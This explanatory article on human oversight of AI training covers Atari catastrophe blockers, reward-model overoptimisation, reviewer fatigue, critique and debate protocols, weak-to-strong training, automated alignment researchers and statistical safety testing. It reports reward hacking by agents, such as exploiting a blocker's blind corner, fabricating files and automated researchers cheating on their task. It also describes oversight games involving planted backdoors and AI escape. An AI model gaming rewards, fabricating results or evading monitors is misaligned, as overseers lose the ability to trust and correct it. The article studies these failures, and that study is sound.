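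In a simulator, the 99 bad decisions hurt nobody. For training that could do real damage, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to prevent all of them. A researcher watched a program learn a slowed-down Atari game and blocked every action that would have led to an outcome the team had declared catastrophic, such as moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong. After about four hours a second network, the blocker, learned to imitate the researcher's decisions and took over. The human time this needs is

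C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time a person takes over one observation, N is the number of catastrophic actions the blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations the person must sit through for each example. In Pong, 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 comes to about 4.4 hours.

The ratio ρ was so low only because the program was still making many mistakes. Once it had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to around 100,000. If it had avoided them that well from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of uninterrupted watching. A faster learner can need more human time than a slow one, because it soon stops making the mistakes that the blocker has to learn from. For another Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge, Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting the examples would take at least a year.

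In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker prevented every catastrophe, while programs without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the blocker reduced the death rate on the first level from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never to zero.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, and the program never completely stopped causing them. Even after it had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten, apparently because continued training undid the effect of the penalty. A check made when the probability was low would have given people little evidence that it would stay low.

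### When a little judgement steers a lot of training

Road Runner was harder partly because a program could raise its score by dying at the right moment, which let it replay part of the first level, where it scored more than it could on the second. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the program learned to wait for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the blocker did not detect the danger, and the death rate climbed almost to that of a program with no oversight.

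In reward hacking, a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. When a system is trained with human feedback, the score comes from a reward model trained on only a small sample of human choices. If the main model trains against the reward model for long enough, it will learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimisation develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using people would have required too many judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained other reward models, most of them far smaller, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and tracked the score that the gold model gave its answers.

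They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own parameters change. In both cases they measured how far the answers had moved from those of the original model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With d as the square root of KL, the gain in gold score was

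best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is roughly the initial gain per unit of movement, and β is how quickly that gain shrinks. With best-of-n, the gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β), then falls, and at twice that distance the gain is zero. With reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and then declines more slowly. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score sees steady progress even after the answers start getting worse.

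Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

They attribute the decline mostly to answers unlike any in the comparisons. For example, if longer answers are usually better among those the judges compared, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then makes answers longer than any the judges compared.

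Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 human comparisons, but improved with more. Using four times as many comparisons helped, while going over the same ones four times did not. Collecting new comparisons during training should also help. If developers split the optimisation into k rounds and train a new reward model for each, the formula predicts an extra gain of β × d × log k, though Gao and colleagues derived this from simplifying assumptions and did not test it.

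### What researchers have found since

Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

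Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how much the number of comparisons matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. They proved, for a simplified model of training, that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the amount of optimisation, measured as KL, σ is how much the answers vary in quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The ceiling depends on whichever runs out first, optimisation or judgement. The logarithm is there because optimisation amounts to picking the best of the answers that people have compared, and the best of a large random batch is only slightly better than the best of a small one. When judgement is the limit, doubling the ceiling takes roughly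 the fourth power of the number of comparisons, which would turn a thousand into a trillion.

The researchers tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model, and measured the results on questions that the reward models had not seen. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable score, or about 95% to 96% when they added random errors to the labels. A plain logarithm without the square root did almost as well in several of these tests, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing returns. No human judges took part, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model.

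Developers can avoid reward models where a computer can check the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on these verifiable rewards helped produce the rapid improvement in AI agents since late 2024. The method suits software best, because a computer can run a program and immediately detect whether it works, but it is a poor fit for law, where checking the work takes a qualified practitioner.

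Human judgement then enters only when somebody writes the check. A computer may apply that check millions of times, the same way each time, so any gap in it lasts for the whole of training. If the check tests a sorting program on five lists, a program that stores the five correct answers will pass, and training will reinforce it as strongly as one that can sort. The Road Runner score was also a perfectly checkable reward, and the program that died on purpose did earn the points it received.

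*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites experiments in which agents that could not complete a task fabricated files or gave unsupported results. During training, a check that tests only whether a file exists would reward fabricating one, but that does not show that such a check caused the agents' behaviour.

### When the judges get tired

Boredom did not affect the gold model's judgements in these experiments. The 833-hour figure in the example is based on the assumption that it doesn't affect people's either, and that a judge who assesses 960 episodes in an eight-hour day looks at the last as carefully as the first.

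Some carelessness does little harm. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Aouad and colleagues added random errors that changed a third of the labels, yet returns diminished in much the same way. Random errors largely cancel out, and in that experiment they fell mostly on pairs of similar quality, where a wrong choice matters little.

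Errors that most judges make in the same direction don't cancel out, and the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More judges watching the same video would also have approved it. The formulas above leave out this kind of error because they measure only how far a reward model departs from its judge, not how far the judge departs from what people want.

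Fatigue and misplaced trust are likely to produce errors of this second kind. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the problem. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skill and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most.

Mitchell and colleagues gather evidence that something similar happens to people who supervise AI agents. Users who face a stream of requests for permission stop reading them closely. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its tests. People also agree with a recommendation more often if they see it before forming their own view. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (March 2026), Gaube, Langer and colleagues draw similar conclusions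 from earlier research. They report that overseers miss errors and sometimes add their own, and that badly designed oversight can make overseers responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

The evidence is uneven. Some of it is programmers' own accounts of how tedious the work is. One much-cited finding, reduced brain connectivity, comes from people who wrote essays with a chatbot, which is a different task from supervising an agent. Still, people have over-trusted automation in so many settings that it would be surprising if they didn't over-trust AI agents too.

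Mitchell and colleagues then conjecture about what happens when a tired overseer approves an agent's plan without reading it properly. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the next version on it. Training then favours whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans, and these further weaken the next overseer's scrutiny.

They call this a potential feedback loop and report no experiment that tests all of it. The evidence just described supports the first step, and there is evidence for part of the third, since users prefer and trust models that flatter them. The second step is less certain. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, but for deployed agents, Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence only that companies *evaluate* them by task completion and user disapproval. A developer who doesn't train on those approvals, or who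 discards the ones that took two seconds, breaks the loop. If developers do train on them, the work of Gao and colleagues gives good reason to expect that optimisation will magnify the reward model's errors.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to weigh, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission as it goes, and that agents are changing faster than people's habits. Their remedies include giving reviewers rest breaks, asking them to record their own view before they see the agent's, and planting known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors would also help to test the conjecture, because they show which approvals deserve any weight.

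### Can a few well-chosen judgements be enough?

The number of episodes people judge may understate how much people influence training, because a model that generalises correctly can apply one judgement to many cases. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 human comparisons, made in less than an hour. The Pong blocker learned from 120 catastrophic actions and also stopped every catastrophe by programs of other designs, including one previously rewarded for causing them. When the first Road Runner blocker failed, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in its training data, and the retrained blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

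The formula of Aouad and colleagues also supports this view. If each judged episode in the earlier example counts as one comparison and all of them are relevant, judging all 10 million episodes instead of 1% takes a hundred times the labour but raises the upper limit on the average gain by only about 17%.

But that ceiling applies to average quality. A system's answers can be excellent on average while it does something disastrous once in a million episodes, and the 1% sample would probably miss it. The cases where few judgements were enough were also simple. Avoiding one strip of the screen is a much narrower lesson than giving honest advice, and even in Road Runner the lesson did not carry over to an unfamiliar corner. A system may also learn something narrower than people intend, as KataGo did when it had to learn each variant of the ring attack separately.

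Choosing the right cases to judge is difficult too. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and sent people the clips that the models disagreed on most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random, and it can't reveal a mistake that all the reward models share. AI systems that point out flaws to the judges might choose cases better, and developers could pause training to give people time to review them.

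Saunders and colleagues could check how well their Pong judgements generalised to new situations, because they knew exactly what counted as a catastrophe and had a program that searched for it. But nobody has a complete list of the ways a chatbot's advice can go wrong.

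## Using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems

People who could never list all the ways a chatbot's advice can go wrong may still recognise a mistake when someone points it out. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. For example, finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 may take trying 24 primes, up to 89, but confirming that 89 × 97 is correct takes one multiplication.

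Using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems works better for some claims than for others. Dividing 8,633 by 89 is enough to show that it isn't prime, but confirming that 8,641 is prime by the same method takes 24 divisions, one for each prime up to its square root. Likewise, a reviewer can quickly confirm a bug on a given line of a program, but confirming that the program has no bugs may take longer than writing it did. Most safety claims are of the harder kind, because they are claims that a system has no serious flaws.

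Scalable oversight methods let people, usually with AI help, judge work they could not judge reliably alone. In most of them, an AI system does the searching and a person checks only what it finds. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment in which people could consult an unreliable chatbot on difficult tasks. The participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

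*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. This suggests that people often misjudge when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. They may still have done better than people without help, which is the comparison that matters for oversight.

### Critique

In critique, a model points out flaws to a human judge. Suppose one model summarises a long contract. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, objects that the summary gives a notice period of 30 days while clause 14 gives 60. The judge reads clause 14 instead of the whole contract, decides whether the objection is right, and scores the summary. The developer can use that score to train the first model or to decide whether to release it.

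*Confirmation bias* (2025) lists self-critique, which William Saunders and others studied in 2022, among the main proposals for letting a weaker system supervise a stronger one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a practical test of AI critique at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where an AI system reviewed submitted papers. The 5,834 responses to a survey of authors, reviewers and organisers favoured the AI reviews over human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But the system misread some equations and tables, had trouble telling serious problems from minor ones, and wrote more than readers wanted.

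People surveyed about the criticism may have misjudged whether it was correct. In a separate test on published papers with deliberately inserted errors, the system caught significantly more of the errors than the language model it was built on. Neither result shows whether human reviewers made better decisions with the system's help.

The judge in a critique hears only the critic's objections, so if the critic misses a flaw, the judge probably will too. A critic rewarded in training for convincing the judge may also learn to invent flaws, and nobody defends the work against these false objections.

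### Debate

In debate, two models argue against each other before a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model, and training rewards whichever model the judge believes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates debate with a model that writes a large change to a piece of software. A second model claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to show that it doesn't. The second disputes only the step where the function calls a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

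In theory, a debate can let a judge check an argument that is too long to read. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is wrong. The critic says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds one step remains, and the judge checks it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that a judge with limited computing power can decide far harder problems through debate than alone.

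The proof assumes that the judge gets the last small question right, and that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the error. Using debate to train real models also assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, and that the two models oppose each other instead of cooperating to fool the judge.

### When neither debater can find the flaw

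Real models can't always find the error in an opponent's argument. Suppose the first debater claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. A quick test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters may know that at least one of the ten claims is false but have no practical way of telling which. If only one is false, the critic has a one-in-ten chance of picking it, and a one-in-a-million chance of picking correctly six rounds in a row, so the liar nearly always wins. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. It arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

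An earlier remedy required the first debater to write out the whole argument in advance, which gives up the main advantage of debate. The prover-estimator protocol, first published in 2025, changes what the critic has to do. One model, the prover, makes and defends a claim. The other, the estimator, only gives probabilities:

1. The estimator gives a probability that the prover's claim is true.
2. The prover states whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
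3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains and the prover loses.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for higher stakes.
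6. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the estimator's new probability.

The estimator no longer has to find the false claim about the large number. It gives each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true and states that exactly one is false, which is consistent with its first estimate that the number is not prime. To gain points, the prover must find a claim for which 90% is badly wrong, but it can't locate the factor either. The claim it picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points, and by about one percentage point after another such round.

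Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover with only moderately more computing. An honest prover is sure of winning only under stricter conditions. It must be able to answer every subclaim that comes up, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must satisfy

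chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each step may be enough to sink the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct arguments of this kind because it can't distinguish them from false ones. That is a safe way to fail, but it would exclude many long chains of reasoning.

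The amount of work required also limits the method. The estimator's work grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, a factor of 128 for two subclaims and about 10.7 billion for ten. The honest prover's guaranteed advantage also shrinks as debates get longer, to 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate of depth d. With ρ at 4 and a depth of 5, the advantage is 1/4,096 of a full point, so a slight bias in the human judgements could outweigh it.

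These are mathematical results about idealised debaters. Three researchers who became co-authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

### What debate does for human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard reading questions. In 2023, Julian Michael and others found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others found the same with language models as debaters. That year, Zachary Kenton and others found that when no text was hidden from AI judges, they often did no better with a debate than by answering directly.

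The largest recent test with people is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technical developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the two statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 participants chose one of the two statements before the debate and again after it.

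Among people who read a debate and judged alone, the share choosing the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one statement and answered the judge's questions, the share did not really change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Combining several people's votes after a debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate together brought no further improvement.

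Debate corrected many mistaken beliefs, but judges who are wrong 42% of the time, when guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, are a weak safeguard. Judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were more accurate, at 75%, but made up only 28% of the total. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts verify them. The questions also required knowledge more than long reasoning, where debate is supposed to help most.

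Debate also takes more of people's time. Six turns of 100 words take about 2.4 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In the earlier example, people judged 1% of ten million training episodes. If they had read a debate each time, they would have needed about 4,000 hours instead of 833. Debate can improve each judgement, but the extra time it takes gives developers a strong incentive to use an AI judge.

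In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the models had already learned many of the facts, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

### Training with an AI judge

A judge that helps people choose between two finished arguments may still fail once a model trains against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

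When the judge scored solutions on its own, the model soon learned to convince it of wrong answers. The model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that attacked each solution. The judge voted eight times, and if six votes went to the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain is small, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This stability matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to fool it sooner, but letting the writer reply to the critic made up for this.

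The critic could also exploit the judge, which favoured length. In early trials it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also kept it from explaining complicated errors properly. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless designers restrict it in some such way.

### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, developers train a stronger model on labels from a weaker model, some of which are wrong. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Collin Burns and others introduced the approach in 2023 to find out whether a model trained this way could outperform the one that supplied its labels.

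A strong model can learn a task from flawed labels if it already has most of the relevant knowledge and the labels mainly show it which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels largely cancel out, as they do with human judges, but the model can easily learn a consistent mistake, such as labelling every red car a sedan.

Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

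The ceiling is what the strong model scores after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the student closes 21 points of the 30-point gap between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.7. A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reaches the ceiling.

The share of the gap that debate recovers depends on the starting point. Kenton and colleagues report 45%, measured from the peak of the model trained without a critic: (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6). The judge itself solved 66.7% of the problems. Measured from there, as in the formula above, debate recovered about 76% of the gap and training without a critic about 56%.

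Both calculations need the correct answers. The experiments imitate a situation where people supervise a system that knows more than they do. Nobody has the correct answers in that situation, so nobody can calculate the PGR. A high average can also hide the errors that matter. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong in exactly the cases its teacher doesn't understand. Its tests of four training methods suggest that unusual variation in the strong model's confidence may give early warning.

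### How far a weaker overseer can reach

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) asked how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or contain an opponent, and measured how skill in each role rose with general capability. They then used these trends to estimate how often a weaker overseer would succeed.

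They measured general capability by Elo ratings, a system from chess, based on users' votes between chatbot answers. A gap of 400 points means that users would prefer the stronger model about ten times out of eleven. At that gap, the estimates were:

| Game | What the overseer must do | Success rate | Who gains more from extra capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% (guessing gives 50%) | Overseer |
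| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault planted in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% | Overseer |

The rates fall further as the gap widens, and in Debate they approach 50%, the rate a judge would get by guessing. Engels and colleagues used simplified games and models that are now well out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's systems. The differences between games are more useful. For example, more capable opponents were better at planting faults that worked, but no better at hiding them.

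These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. The chain works only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' chances. If one overseer has a 40% chance of success across the whole gap and each of four smaller steps has an 85% chance, the chain has a 52% chance (0.85⁴). In games that favour the opponent, a single step can be better. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but models that the first model helped to train may miss the same flaws it does.

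### AI systems that do the safety research

AI can also speed up alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes alignment methods, runs the experiments and reports the results.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve weak-to-strong training on two small models. In this kind of training, a weak model teaches a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23, where 1 would mean that the strong model did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. After five more days and about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97. Their best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but it brought no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic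 tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it bypassed the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten known failures:

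| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Drops a true answer because the user disagrees |
| Jailbreaks | Carries out a harmful request wrapped in a trick |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions planted in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unneeded advantage |
| Deception | States, under pressure, something at odds with what it holds true |
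| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information inappropriately |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of meeting the goal |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently where it lacks knowledge |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method and applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests of the failure and rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The score on each test was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests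 and none of it on a third scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing a total of 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas before submitting them, while the agents revised theirs over many rounds. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so it is partly luck. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and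 people refine what the agents find.

Anthropic's blog published the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title describes the result better, because the agents could work only on failures that already had a test. They speed up the repair of known flaws but don't address unknown ones. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of work, since each experiment would then take days instead of half an hour.

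In a smaller experiment closer to the future need to supervise stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's score to 65% in simulated conversations that test for all ten failures. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. The two models were close in capability, so the result is little evidence about supervising a much stronger system.

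### Who assesses the assessor?

All these methods give part of the assessment to a model that people also have to assess. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the code for cheating. If a developer trained the assessor too fast for anyone to find out what it had learned, people may have two unassessed systems instead of one.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares the danger to a game of telephone, in which an instruction to check work carefully gradually becomes an instruction to make the work look carefully checked. This can happen without any model intending harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe system.

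Still, people can test an assessor more easily if its job is narrower than that of the system it assesses. They can plant known flaws in programs or documents and count how many it finds, whereas nobody can list everything a general-purpose model might do. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a similar argument in Transformer's article. He thinks people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superhuman system directly.

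Developers can also freeze an assessor and keep using it. If they spend six months assessing one model, they can use that model to assess every version they release over the following year without repeating the six months of work. An older model also has a longer record, though three years of use did not reveal KataGo's weakness. The main drawback is that the frozen assessor falls further behind with each release, and eventually a newer model has to replace it.

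Each handover is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues give a formula for how long such a process would last if failures were independent and permanent. With a 5% chance of failure at each handover, the chance that none has failed drops to half after about 13.5 handovers. That takes a little over nine months with a handover every three weeks, and more than three years with one every three months.

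Several assessors would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose three assessors each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only one flaw in a thousand. But if half of each assessor's misses are flaws that all three miss, about 50 in a thousand get through, and adding a hundred more assessors of the same kind would hardly change that.

Carro and colleagues saw something like this when they instructed AI judges to start from true or false beliefs and then discuss a debate. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Using seven copies instead of three did not significantly improve accuracy. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels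 were also assigned different personalities, so the gain may not be due entirely to the mix of models. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they may share mistakes.

People can check a sample of the assessor's decisions. The agents in the August study wrote a short paper on each of their 1,601 methods before seeing its results, so that a person could follow what they had done. Reading all the papers at half an hour each would take about 800 hours, but reading one in twenty, or about 80, would take 40. The study's monitoring system flagged 39 of the methods as cheating, most of them reruns of an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, so a sample of 80 would contain about two of those.

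Spot checks only catch errors that people recognise when they see them. A person can confirm a multiplication or look up a clause in a contract, and a simple program can verify a formal proof, so for claims like these it doesn't matter much who trained the assessor. Nobody can yet break down the claim that a model will never deceive its users into steps that are this easy to check. Even if three AI assessors and a human reviewer all accept that claim, they may all have missed the same thing.

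## How much testing a safety claim needs, and how testing can be sped up

People can test a claim even when they can't check it step by step. They can run the system many times, count its failures, and use the count to set an upper limit on its failure rate, the expected number of failures per mile, hour or use under stated conditions. They can do this without understanding the system, which helps when its behaviour comes from training. But rarer failures take more runs to rule out, and ruling out failures that kill people can take an enormous number.

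### How long a clean run has to be

Suppose a system fails with probability F each time someone uses it, and one use doesn't affect the next. The chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − F)^n. A system that fails once in 100 uses on average has a 37% chance of working 100 times in a row, but only a 5% chance of working 299 times in a row. So 299 uses without a failure are fairly good evidence that a system fails less than once in 100 uses.

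In general, to claim with confidence C that the failure rate is below F, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate F would complete it with probability 1 − C:

(1 − F)^n = 1 − C, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below a small value F takes about n = 3/F trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − F) is close to −F. Supporting a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. If the system fails once during the test, the requirement rises to about 4.7/F trials, and with two failures to about 6.3/F.

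The 95% means that a system right at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. A system that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies this formula to self-driving cars. In 2013, traffic in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

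That is the best case, because it assumes nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "simply drive their way to safety". They also pointed out that cars become harder to assess as they get safer, because testers have fewer failures to count.

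The table applies the same formulas to a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer reported injuries than human drivers (77 per 100 million miles), if none occur | 3.9 million | 1 week |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 69 weeks |
| Fewer deaths than human drivers, if one occurs | 435 million | 2 years |
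| Half as many deaths as human drivers, if none occur | 550 million | 2.6 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 42 years |

### What Waymo's miles support

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.3 million miles in six years. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now covers that distance in a few days. In June, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 and were adding more than 4 million every week. Waymo's online safety data put the total at 271.3 million by the end of June, so at that pace it passed 275 million in early July.

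This does not establish that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. The formula requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. The company says it hasn't yet driven enough miles to detect a significant difference in deaths in the areas where it operates. The 2013 rate is also a poor match because it covers every kind of road and vehicle in the country, while Waymo's comparisons cover only surface streets in five urban areas.

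The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo's percentages imply only about 3 crashes of the second kind, where human drivers would have had about 58. By the standard calculation for rare counts, 3 crashes are compatible with a long-run average as high as 9. That would still be about 85% fewer than human drivers, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

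The count is only 3, though, so three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%. Some could be missing, because Waymo takes this category from police reports and marks a crash as unknown when it can't get the report in time. But anyone can reproduce the figures from crash reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, and the methods have passed peer review.

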